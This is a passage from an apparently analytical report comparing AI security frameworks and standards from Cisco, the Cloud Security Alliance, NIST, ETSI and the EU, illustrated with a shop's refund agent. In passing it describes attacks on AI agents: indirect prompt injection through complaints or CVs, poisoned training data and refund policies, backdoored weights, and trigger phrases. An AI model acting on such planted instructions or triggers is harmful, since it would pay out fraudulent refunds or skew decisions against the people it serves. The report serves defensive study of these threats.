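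This level of detail suits people who test systems, because they can turn each entry into an exercise. Google has one entry for data poisoning, while Cisco's supply-chain list has separate entries for poisoned training data, tampered labels, and backdoors planted directly in the weights. Some of Cisco's categories overlap, however. Cisco files "detection evasion" under supply-chain compromise, though Chang and colleagues acknowledge that it helps with nearly every other objective. A company that tested only the objectives it cared about could miss detection evasion.

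Cisco's framework is weakest on defenses. Chang and colleagues write that defenders can match each objective to controls that prevent, detect or correct an attack, but that the first release does not cover these comprehensively. For now, a company that finds it is vulnerable to tool spoofing will often have to look elsewhere for a remedy.

The same report compares Cisco's framework with its rivals on seven dimensions. Cisco gives itself a "Yes" on all seven and gives no rival more than one. The dimensions include "unified integration" and the handling of several agents and several kinds of media, which are also among the framework's design principles. One column, headed "Industry", combines an unspecified number of other frameworks into a single score. The comparison is a fair guide to Cisco's aims but poor evidence that Cisco has met them better than its rivals, especially as it sells security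 products to the companies it hopes will use the framework.

The frameworks' counts are not comparable because they measure different things. Google lists 15 risks, the Alliance lists 243 things to prove, and Cisco lists 112 variants of attacks. Splitting an entry in two also raises a framework's count without adding any protection.

### A "trust framework" for one's own agents

In February 2026 the Alliance published *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), a control framework that an organisation applies to agents inside its own systems. Despite its name, it does not solve the shop's problem with the stranger's assistant.

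The framework consists of five questions about each agent: who it is, what it is doing, what data it takes in and puts out, where it can go, and what happens if it goes wrong. An agent moves up through four levels named after jobs. An "Intern" can only read and report. A "Junior" proposes actions that a person must approve, a "Senior" acts and notifies people afterwards, and a "Principal" acts alone within its domain. The agent must pass five gates for each promotion, covering performance, security, business value, incidents and formal approval.

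The Alliance gives automated refunds, within limits, as an example of Senior work. To reach that level, the shop's agent would have to spend at least four weeks as a Junior, and people would have to accept more than 95% of its recommendations. The Alliance names approval fatigue as a main risk for Juniors, but a tired reviewer who approves everything would push the agent towards promotion. A good record with honest customers also shows little about how the agent would handle a complaint written to deceive it. The Alliance requires penetration testing for a Senior agent, but adversarial testing only for a Principal, so the shop could let its agent pay out money without the test that matters most for prompt injection. These faults are fixable, and the idea is reasonable, since giving an agent more freedom in stages is better than giving it everything on the first day.

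The Alliance's framework still would not help with the assistant that asks for $40 to be sent to a new bank account. The assistant's own maker would assign its level, and the shop would have no particular reason to believe it. A trust framework would need rules that bind both companies and determine who bears a loss, and its five elements include neither. The full specification is in a public repository run by MassiveScale.AI, a company that offers training, implementation help and certification.

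### What the coverage studies measured

Some researchers have tried to score frameworks themselves. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that three documents leave between 69% and 80% of risks unaddressed: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a data-protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, the European Commission's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. The study did not include SAIF, the Alliance's matrix or Cisco's framework.

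Five researchers read the documents line by line and logged every passage that could weaken security if a company followed it as written. They found 136 such concerns and scored each by multiplying its likelihood (1 to 5) by its severity (1 to 4). Four industry experts then reviewed a selection, mostly from the worst-rated concerns, and the team kept a concern if three of the four accepted it. Agreement among the researchers was high, between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

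The researchers calculate the headline percentage by dividing the number of concerns rated high or extremely high by the total number of concerns. This gives the share of a document's faults that are serious, not, as the name suggests, the share of all risks that the document ignores. Risks the document handles well are not counted, so a document with a single fault would score 100% if that fault were serious.

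The figures are also hard to reproduce. The detailed chapters give the number of concerns at each level, but applying the study's formula to those numbers produces different shares.

| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Resulting share | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |

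The researchers may have used a different cut-off for the headline figure, but the discussion of results gives yet another number for NIST, 56.41%. The three documents score almost the same on the detailed counts, which leaves no clear ranking. The individual findings are more useful than the percentages. For instance, the auditors note that NIST refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, so two companies could follow the same guidance and do quite different things.

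The team concedes that its ratings rest on judgement, that four experts is a small number, and that it assumed each document stood alone and companies implemented it flawlessly. It also acknowledges that ALTAI and the ICO toolkit were never security standards, and the study tests what happens when companies treat them as if they were.

In March 2026, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) made a larger comparison, scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. The OWASP Agentic Security Initiative, part of a nonprofit known for its lists of software flaws, produced the framework with the highest overall score, 65.3%. Scores were lowest for data leakage and unpredictable agent behaviour.

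The problem here is the list of threats. A generative AI model produced about 1,700 candidates, and one certified professional did the first review. The prompts required the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI systems, including in NIST's publications. This keeps the list focused on new threats, but before scoring begins it also removes much of what older frameworks cover. NIST's framework was among those scored, so it was bound to appear to cover little.

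Nguyen and colleagues report that no framework covers a majority of any category, which seems to contradict an overall score of 65.3%. Most likely, the three-point scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by three, so a framework that addressed nothing would still get 33%.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) observes that NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act do not refer to agents, which anyone can confirm by searching the text. The frameworks from Google, Cisco and the Alliance do. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) rates five general frameworks and finds that all of them deal with accountability only in broad terms. Three have no mechanism for dealing with staff adopting AI faster than anyone writes rules for it.

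*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades AI companies' own safety policies, and states that its criteria test whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good. Even a perfect score would therefore only describe what a policy says. None of these studies counts breaches, so none can show that adopting a framework makes a company safer. To find out, researchers would have to track breaches over time at companies that adopted a framework and at similar companies that did not. They would also have to control for security spending, because companies keen to adopt a framework probably spend more on security anyway.

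### The checklist objection

Critics worry that a long framework turns security into paperwork. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* warns of a "false sense of security" when companies focus on compliance and overlook what the standard leaves out. It also cites research suggesting that rewards and penalties for compliance give companies little reason to do more than the minimum.

This could happen with SAIF. In Google's *Risk Self Assessment*, a company answers questions such as whether it tests its models against hostile inputs, and gets a report on the relevant risks. Microsoft could presumably have answered yes about Copilot while the gap that EchoLeak used was still open. LiteLLM's maintainers could truthfully have told any assessor that they scanned its components. Google says its *Agent Risk Self Assessment* is for "informational purposes only" and disclaims liability for what follows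 from using it.

Part of the trouble is that nobody knows how to measure security directly. In *On AI Security*, Schneier recommends a report that dismisses benchmarks as a way to measure AI security. The report describes how software security moved over 30 years from attacking finished programs towards standards that examine how a company works. Frameworks list activities because assessors can check them. An article in SC Media makes nearly the opposite complaint, that existing AI frameworks are too fragmented and too hard to enforce. Enforcement would help with companies that do nothing, but it would also give other companies a stronger reason to do only what the framework lists.

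Supporters of broad frameworks can reply that they are valuable because they show each team what the others control. Google wrote its primer for both security staff and AI developers, reasoning that security staff often don't know how models are built and that developers' choices can affect security far from where they are made. The poisoning example supports this, since a data team working alone would probably have found only one of the five controls.

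The reply is convincing about how to use a framework, but much less convincing about what a completed one proves. The shop would learn more if its web developers, its payments staff and whoever edits the refund policy spent an afternoon tracing one fraudulent refund through Google's map than if it ticked 24 boxes. They might well discover that nobody had been checking changes to the policy. But they would need to ask about the refund policy themselves, since Google's list assigns poisoning to someone else. They would also need to invite the person who manages the shop's outside subscriptions, who would know about a forgotten token like Zscaler's.

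## The United States: adding AI to an existing catalogue of controls

Google's risk map covers the parts of security specific to AI and leaves the rest to whatever programme a company already runs. NIST instead started with its existing general catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies have to use, and since 2025 it has been working out how those controls apply to AI.

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives two reasons for building on the existing catalogue. An AI system's security is closely tied to the security of the infrastructure underneath it, and many organisations already use the catalogue and have people who plan and assess its controls. The first reason is close to the six agencies' view that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. NIST also had encouragement from a workshop, whose feedback it credited when it announced the project in August 2025 in *Control Overlays for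 Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. But people who attend NIST workshops probably use its frameworks already, so they were unlikely to ask for a new one.

NIST has a framework written only for AI, the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which did badly in the coverage studies. It covers all kinds of AI risk, including bias and unreliable output, but contains no catalogue of security controls. NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor, called "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", on 9 December 2026.

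"SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term that a White House executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, told federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Researchers usually reserve the term for machines far more capable than people, but NIST now applies it to all AI, including programs that sort CVs. Because NIST has left its older documents unchanged, one project can go by two names. For example, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) became COSIS in October. The NIST centre that works with the AI industry, once the US AI Safety Institute, as ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) mentions, had already become the Center for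 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before the order.

### Outcomes, controls and overlays

NIST's scheme consists of a list of results an organisation should achieve, a catalogue of ways to achieve them, and instructions for adapting the catalogue to AI.

The results, or "outcomes", come from the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary NIST document for organising a security programme. One outcome is that people and programs have only the access permissions they need. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596), by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), uses these outcomes to organise guidance on AI. NIST divides the subject into securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. At the furniture shop, protecting the refund agent belongs to the first area, using AI to spot odd patterns of refunds belongs to the second,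 and stopping a customer who fakes a photo of a broken lamp with an image generator belongs to the third.

An outcome doesn't specify a method. To find one, the shop can turn to the catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. Each control has a code, such as AC-06 for least privilege, where "AC" means access control. A control consists of a requirement and a discussion that explains it. Some requirements have blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for flaws. Many controls also have optional enhancements, marked by a second number in brackets. Hardly any organisation needs the whole catalogue, so each picks a low, moderate or high baseline according to the harm a breach could do, and adjusts the selection from there.

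An overlay is a ready-made set of adjustments for one kind of technology or setting. Its authors can bring in controls from outside the baseline, fill in the blanks, reword a requirement or expand its discussion. COSAiS is NIST's project to write overlays for AI, and it has five proposed use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies from past data, as in credit decisions
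- using a single AI agent
- using several agents that work together
- developing AI, for the companies that build the models

NIST plans to explain the method in IR 8605 and publish the overlays as 8605A (predictive AI), 8605B (generative AI), 8605C (developers) and 8605D (both agent cases). Organisations can combine the overlays. The shop would want those for generative AI and agents, and would hope the company hosting its model followed the one for developers.

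### One control, from catalogue to overlay

NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of the predictive overlay for a workshop in January. It works through eleven controls, including AC-06.

Suppose the furniture shop adds a model that predicts how likely each return is to be fraudulent, and retrains it every month on past returns. Control AC-06 in the catalogue requires an organisation to give users, and programs acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. This control is part of the moderate baseline, so a shop that had adopted that baseline would already be applying it.

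NIST keeps the least privilege requirement unchanged and adds a discussion extending it to models and the pipelines that train them. It counts AI agents among the "non-human identities" that the control covers. It suggests separate identities for the training pipeline, the service that runs the model and the program that monitors it, with each service account restricted to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. It also expects the necessary permissions to change over the life of the system.

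A small shop might run all three programs under one account, since they all belong to "the fraud system". An attacker who took over the scoring service, perhaps through a malicious photo, could also edit the records of past returns, so that next month's model would be trained to treat the attacker's returns as honest. If the shop follows the overlay, the scoring service can read the finished model and the return it is scoring, but it cannot access the training records. The attacker might still approve a few bad returns before anyone noticed, but could not corrupt later versions of the model.

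NIST links AC-06 to two entries in its 2025 list of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which cover poisoning of the model and poisoning of its training data. The control therefore protects the model and data layers, although the shop would enforce it through account management in the infrastructure layer. But least privilege would not stop a fraudster who makes honest returns for a year to influence the training data, because those records arrive by the permitted route.

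The overlay adds no new duty here. AC-06 already covers programs, so a careful reader could have worked out the same arrangement from it. But an administrator who has never trained a model may not know that training, scoring and monitoring are separate jobs, which the new discussion explains.

The rest of the sample follows the same pattern. NIST's summary table shows that it would give all eleven controls a new discussion and leave their requirements unchanged. Only one control, vulnerability scanning, would also get a suggestion for its blank: scan when the system goes live, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk.

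The choice of controls matters more than their wording. Six of the eleven are enhancements that the moderate baseline leaves out, including measures to stop data leaving the system and threat modelling by developers. A company that had followed only that baseline would have to add them if it adopted the overlay. NIST names 48 further candidates, from checking inputs to automatic voltage controls for power equipment, and says the list is not complete. The list is impressively broad, and few AI-specific frameworks would include voltage controls.

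### Where the old controls fit badly

One suggestion in the outline would cause problems if NIST applied it to language models. Under a control for detecting unauthorised commands, NIST proposes checking incoming data for system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This is reasonable for a model that turns sensor readings into a forecast, because such a model does not follow instructions. David C warned against making the comparison with SQL injection for language models.

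The agent overlays will also need a more demanding version of least privilege. NIST's discussion allows for permissions that change over a system's life, perhaps a few times a year. The browser agent that Christodorescu and colleagues described would need permissions that change with each instruction. The catalogue has controls that would help, including one on enforcing access decisions, but someone still has to write the access policy. NIST could add new controls as well as reinterpret old ones, since it asked reviewers to propose any that SP 800-53 lacks.

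A more immediate difficulty is that NIST assumes an organisation using the overlays already has a security programme and has put the whole moderate baseline in place. This makes each overlay much shorter, but the companies most in need of help may not have done that work. LiteLLM's pipeline let a scanner read the credentials for publishing releases, which is a plain breach of the existing AC-06 control, without any additions for AI. An AI overlay would have been written for companies that had already fixed this. NIST seems aware of the problem, since it asked reviewers specifically about the assumption, invited alternatives, and said it intended to revisit it.

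### What was ready in December 2026

NIST had not published a finished overlay for any kind of AI by its latest project update, and the agent overlays were the furthest from completion.

| Document | What it contributes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | General catalogue of controls | Final and in use |
| AI 100-2 | Names and descriptions of attacks on AI | Final, March 2025 |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Outcomes for AI security | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
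| IR 8605 and 8605A | Method, and the predictive overlay | Annotated outline, January 2026 |
| IR 8605B and 8605C | Overlays for generative AI and for developers | Planned; no draft on the project page in October 2026 |
| IR 8605D | Overlay for single and multiple agents | Planned; no draft on the project page in October 2026 |
| SP 2400-102 | Names and descriptions of attacks, with a focus on agents | Public draft, November 2026 |
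| SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 | General management of AI risk | Draft, December 2026 |

In its January outline, NIST promised drafts of IR 8605 and 8605A by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June. It planned to release the other volumes through 2026 and finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources". But the January outline was still the latest text available when NIST updated *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* on 20 October to reflect the new terminology, so the first deadline had apparently passed without a draft.

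The Cyber AI Profile is further along, though it is still labelled an "initial preliminary draft". Comments on it closed in January 2026 and will feed into an initial public draft, itself an early stage. NIST held three online working sessions in April and May. The project's home page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

A shop that wanted to secure its refund agent in December 2026 could still have used SP 800-53, but it would have had to tailor the controls itself. For example, it would have had to decide whether the agent and the scheduling tool it calls should share an identity. Another shop might have decided differently, and neither would have violated any guidance. These differences are tolerable when each company only wants to protect itself, but they make it hard for one company to interpret another's claim to "follow NIST".

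### Common names for attacks

On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of SP 2400-102, a taxonomy of attacks on AI and ways to mitigate them, which forms part of the groundwork for the agent overlays. The draft has the same title as the 2025 list but concentrates on agents and includes a separate index of attacks on them. NIST classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when they happen, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December.

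NIST builds its overlays from the taxonomy. According to the outline, it takes the attacks and mitigations in the taxonomy, finds the matching controls in SP 800-53, works out which of those the moderate baseline already contains, and then tailors the controls for the use case. Without a decent list of attacks on agents, NIST would have had little to match controls against in an agent overlay. This may be one reason the agent volume comes last, although predictive AI is also older and better understood.

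NIST hopes that the taxonomy will establish "a common language" for other standards and practice guides. A common language would help, because Google and Cisco categorize the same attacks differently. If each framework listed NIST's code beside its own term for an attack, a company comparing two frameworks could quickly see which attacks both cover and which only one covers.

This is voluntary, however, and a vendor with its own list may prefer to promote that list. A common vocabulary would also have limited value between strangers. The maker of a customer's shopping assistant could tell the furniture shop, in NIST terminology, that it defends against indirect prompt injection, but the shop would be no better able to check the claim.

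### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST is addressing the problem of agents that deal with other organisations through a separate programme, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which it launched on 17 February 2026 and which CAISI leads. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warns that people will not adopt agents widely if they cannot rely on them, or if the agents cannot work with one another and with outside systems. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out three strands of work.

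- On standards, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in what exists and writes voluntary guidelines for industry to build on. It also works to keep the United States influential in international standards bodies.
- On protocols, it looks for barriers that stop agents from different makers working together. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, pays for the development and security of open-source projects in this area.
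- On research, it studies how agents can prove who they are, and develops security tests that could inform protocol design and help buyers compare products.

The programme began mostly with consultation. CAISI requested information on threats to agents and ways of securing them, NIST invited comments on a concept paper about agent identity, and CAISI planned sessions in April on barriers to adoption in finance, health care and education. In SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026), Gunter Ollmann, the technology chief of the security-testing company Cobalt, said that "standards alone will not prevent abuse" and that testing has to develop alongside them. He has a commercial interest in testing, but EchoLeak supports his point, since researchers found it by attacking the product.

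The initiative addresses only some of the parts of a trust framework that Temoshok and Abruzzi described for NIST in 2018. It could produce good technical rules, and its security tests might eventually provide evidence that an agent follows them. But none of its three strands deals with contracts or with who pays when an agent causes a loss. NIST also lists "cementing U.S. dominance" among the initiative's aims, which may make it harder to get a French shop and a Japanese software company to accept the same rules.

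### Who has to follow any of this

Extending the catalogue appeals to organisations that already use SP 800-53. Their assessors know what evidence to ask for under AC-06, and can check a training pipeline in the same visit as the payroll system. A new AI framework would need its own assessors, compliance software and probably its own budget. Extending the catalogue also avoids an artificial boundary between AI security and ordinary security. The thieves at Drift stole tokens without touching the model, and a team responsible only for "AI risks" might reasonably have thought the theft was someone else's job.

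Most private companies, though, are free to ignore NIST's guidance. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm that advises companies on these rules, notes that the guidance still often influences what government buyers require and what regulators expect, especially in finance. A bank therefore has good reason to read the overlays when they are published. An online furniture shop has no financial supervisor and probably no federal contracts, but it may benefit indirectly if the company that hosts its model wants to sell to the government and adopts the controls for all its customers. The European Union has put some security duties for AI into law, but the shop's American supplier would be following NIST's guidance mainly for commercial reasons.

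### The stranger's assistant again

Even with full adoption, the shop could not tell whether the customer had authorised their assistant's request to send $40 to a new bank account. Under AC-06, the shop can only limit the assistant to very little access.

The catalogue does contain controls for dealing with outsiders. One of the 48 candidates in the outline is CA-03, on information exchange, which requires an organisation to approve its exchanges with other systems and manage them under an agreement. This works for a shop and its payment provider, who know each other and expect to do business for years, but it works badly for an assistant that contacts the shop once about a lamp. It also brings back the problem of needing a separate agreement for every pair of organisations. The multi-agent use case may not help much either, because NIST describes agents that "operate cooperatively" towards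 complex goals, whereas the shop and a dishonest customer want opposite things.

SP 800-53 could still become part of a trust framework, because the US government has used it that way before. Under FedRAMP, a programme launched in 2011, the government drew requirements for cloud services from the catalogue, had independent assessors check providers against them, and published a list of the services that passed. One agency could then rely on a review done for another. The controls had already existed for years, and FedRAMP added common rules, assessors and a public list. It also had the advantage of a single government that could tell its agencies to take part.

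## European and international standards: a baseline, and a law waiting for its standard

The US government could tell its own agencies to use FedRAMP, but it left most private companies free to ignore NIST. The European Union has gone further by requiring makers of certain AI systems, by law, to protect them against attack. The law leaves the technical details to standards, and the security standard is still a draft. Another European body has finished a general standard for AI security, but the law gives companies no special treatment for following it.

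### ETSI's baseline

The finished standard is EN 304 223, from ETSI, a European standards body that began in telecommunications. Cadzow's *Polish presidency AI workshop* explains that ETSI based the first version on a UK public consultation about a code of practice. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* also traces it to guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. ETSI published that version as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted it as a full European standard in December. National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

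ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out 13 principles across five stages of a system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Nine of the 13 belong to the first two stages. Each principle contains numbered provisions, 72 in total in the April version, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. In the provisions, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

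Most of the duties fall on three roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators run it, and data custodians control the data it needs. The other two roles, end-users and "affected entities", are mainly people to inform and protect. One company can hold several roles, and the furniture shop would probably hold all three, since it built its refund agent around a rented model, runs the agent and controls the refund policy.

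The custodian role corrects a weakness in Google's map, which assigns data poisoning to model creators and so leads the shop to overlook its refund policy. ETSI's custodians are responsible for any data the system uses, and must track versions of their assets and secure them. But ETSI defines data poisoning as an attack on training data, so a manager who searched the standard for that term could still overlook the policy.

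One of the standard's more specific provisions requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risk of those permissions. The shop's agent needs to issue refunds to the card used for payment, but not to change a customer's bank details. Zscaler's leftover Drift token would not have met this requirement, although the provision does not specify how often a company should check permissions.

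The other provision covers training data from public sources. Developers must document where the data came from and how they used it, and ETSI recommends recording at least the web address and the time of collection. If a researcher discovers that a fraudster's web pages pair "blue heron" with approved refunds, a developer with these records can check whether and when it collected those pages. The records don't keep the pages out of the training data, but ETSI reasons that developers will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all.

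The standard reaches all four layers:

| Layer | Examples of what ETSI requires | Who would do it for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Check and clean data; document public training data | The model's maker; the shop for its own records |
| Model | Publish cryptographic hashes so that others can verify model components | The model's maker, if it hands components over |
| APIs | Protect an API offered to customers, for instance by limiting the rate of queries | The company that hosts the model |
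| Infrastructure | Separate development environments; follow secure supply-chain processes | Both companies |

It covers this much in 16 pages by leaving out detail. For example, it requires "secure software supply chain processes" without listing any, so LiteLLM's managers could have read it and still let their pipeline install an unpinned scanner. ETSI puts implementation examples in a separate guide and the method for assessing conformity in a separate specification. Most of the principles also point to outside documents, including ISO 27001 and Google's SAIF, but an organization can conform without following them.

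ETSI recognizes that some attacks have no complete fix. A developer that cannot resolve a threat must tell the system operator, who must tell the users. This is probably the standard's most useful rule for prompt injection, because the warning would lead the shop to enforce a refund cap outside the model.

### What Article 15 requires

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and others serve sensitive purposes such as hiring. The refund agent is almost certainly neither. But a program that screens CVs for a recruiter is normally high-risk, so these duties would apply to the system attacked in David C's example, where an applicant hides instructions in a CV.

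Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders who try to change its behavior by exploiting its weaknesses. The article lists poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. It does not specify how a system should be tested against these threats. For a CV-screening program, for example, it does not set how many hostile CVs the program must withstand or who should write them.

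A harmonised standard is supposed to answer such questions. The European Commission asks the standards bodies to write one. Once they publish it, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law and, if so, lists it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A provider that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities initially assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider that uses another method must show that its security is "appropriate". Most companies will prefer the standard, which gives the people who write it considerable power. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how they work.

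This arrangement is closer to a trust framework than anything NIST has published for AI. It combines technical rules, legal penalties, a conformity assessment and a declaration that a buyer can rely on without negotiating a security contract. But the assessment is often weak because, among the sensitive uses, only biometric systems such as facial recognition currently involve outside assessors. The maker of a CV screener, for example, checks its own product. The declaration also covers the product as sold, but not what a particular customer has authorised it to do.

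### The draft standard

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that work together, are writing the security standard for Article 15, prEN 18282 ("pr" marks a draft). The May 2026 text, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), starts with the system's circumstances, then covers vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and then safeguards, tests and documentation.

The maker of the CV screener would first record where the CVs come from and what the program can do with them. They would also note that the model cannot reliably separate instructions from other text (a vulnerability) and that applicants have a motive to exploit this (a threat). If the risk mattered, the maker would choose safeguards, test them and document the results. For each main type of attack, the draft groups safeguards by whether they prevent, detect, respond to or resolve the attack, or limit the damage.

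The draft defines data poisoning more broadly than ETSI does. Its definition includes poisoning of material that a system retrieves while running, so a tampered refund policy counts. The draft also defines indirect prompt injection, but it covers threats specific to generative AI in a single section of about a page, without the five-part structure it uses for data poisoning.

CEN and CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for judging whether a safeguard is adequate, and include a clause on acceptance criteria for tests. They also let a provider use other measures if a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as the provider justifies the choice in writing. That flexibility is sensible while defences are immature, but two makers of CV screeners could both claim to follow the standard with quite different levels of protection.

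Like Google's map, the draft leaves out conventional cybersecurity, so a maker could follow it carefully and still lose its customers' data as Salesloft did.

The project began in October 2024, according to the project page of DIN, the German standards body. The draft was due out for comment by August 2025 but did not go out until 7 May 2026, according to iTeh (2026), an online catalogue of standards. The public enquiry listed by DIN (2026) closed on 15 July. By December 2026 the final standard had still not appeared. Following it can give a presumption of conformity only after CEN and CENELEC have dealt with the comments and approved a final text, and the Commission has reviewed it.

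### Why the deadline moved

In May 2023 the Commission asked for the AI Act standards by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records. In October 2025 they adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work. In November the Commission told the standards bodies' AI committee that the standards were urgent and long overdue, according to a trade-union account, *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

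The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the EU adopted an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays the duties until 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses and until 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

The regulation cites missing standards as one reason for the delay, along with missing guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. Keeping the old date would also, according to the regulation, have raised costs without justification. That is plausible, since a company that built its own security case in 2026 might have had to redo it when the standard arrived. But politicians also presented the amendment as a way to cut burdens and protect European competitiveness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act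 too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On that view, the EU has postponed the rules without fixing the underlying problem. Finished standards would have removed one argument for delay, but perhaps not the political pressure for it.

The new dates do not depend on the standards. If prEN 18282 is late again, makers of CV screeners will still have to satisfy Article 15 from 2 December 2027, without the presumption of conformity. Systems already on the market by then are largely exempt until their makers change the design significantly. The exemption will probably matter less for products built on language models, which makers revise often, than for medical devices that stay the same for years.

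### The Cyber Resilience Act as a second route

A provider may also be able to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through another law. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which include both hardware and software. Prighter's *High-risk AI systems* reproduces its Article 12, under which a high-risk AI system within the scope of both laws counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if three conditions hold:

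- The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements.
- The manufacturer's processes meet that law's requirements too.
- The manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 demands.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the shortcut as if meeting the essential requirements were enough. The third condition matters because without it a manufacturer could secure the servers and ignore data poisoning. Under Recital 77 of the AI Act, the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider AI-specific weaknesses such as data poisoning. The AI Act still governs accuracy and robustness and, in general, the procedure for assessing the system.

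The Digital Omnibus copied this rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find, without changing how the two laws interact. The combination makes sense because the Cyber Resilience Act covers the ordinary security that prEN 18282 leaves out. Together, the two laws come closer than anything else in European law to requiring one company to secure all four layers of a product.

It does not avoid the wait for standards, however. Hannes Snellman, another law firm, says Article 12 starts to apply on 11 December 2027, nine days after the first high-risk duties. The Cyber Resilience Act needs harmonised standards of its own, and the first European standard to support it came out only on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. In July the Commission had proposed delaying that year's drafting deadlines by two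 months, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) explains.

### Certifying a process, not a system

Companies that want a certificate now can use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to manage its AI. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets these requirements.

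Suppose the furniture shop has such a certificate. Its procedure requires a test before each new version of the refund agent goes live, and the auditor finds complete records of those tests. But the staff tested the agent with 50 polite complaints, none of which contained hidden instructions. A rival that tested its agent with 5,000 hostile complaints could hold the same certificate. The auditor has confirmed that the shop follows its process, but a customer learns little from this about whether the agent can resist hidden instructions. Salesloft's ISO 27001 certificate had the same limit, since it also covered a management system.

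Testing the agent directly would produce better evidence, but only of how one version performed against the attacks the testers tried. If the hosting company updates the model a week later, the result may no longer hold. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new model and testing it again, and only a decent process will ensure that somebody does. A process certificate is therefore some evidence of how a company will behave after the assessors leave, but a buyer should also ask for the test results.

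The same difference affects the order in which Europe's standards have arrived. By late October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published only one of the harmonised standards for the AI Act, and it covers quality management. iTeh's entry for that standard (2026) describes it as requirements for organisations that provide AI systems, so it too concerns a process. CEN and CENELEC's standard for the security of the system itself, prEN 18282, is still in draft. It keeps management separate from system security, and includes an AI management system only in an annex of recommendations.

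ISO/IEC 27090 is closer to the technical problem. ISO/IEC (2026) published it on 14 October 2026 as guidance on security threats specific to AI. The official abstract, which *ISO/IEC 27090* reproduces, mentions data poisoning and model theft, and says that established security practices remain essential. Because the standard offers guidance rather than requirements, it gives auditors no criteria for passing or failing. ISO/IEC 42001 could lead the shop to make somebody responsible for the refund policy, and ISO/IEC 27090 could help that person recognise tampering, but a customer would still not know whether anyone had checked the policy this month.

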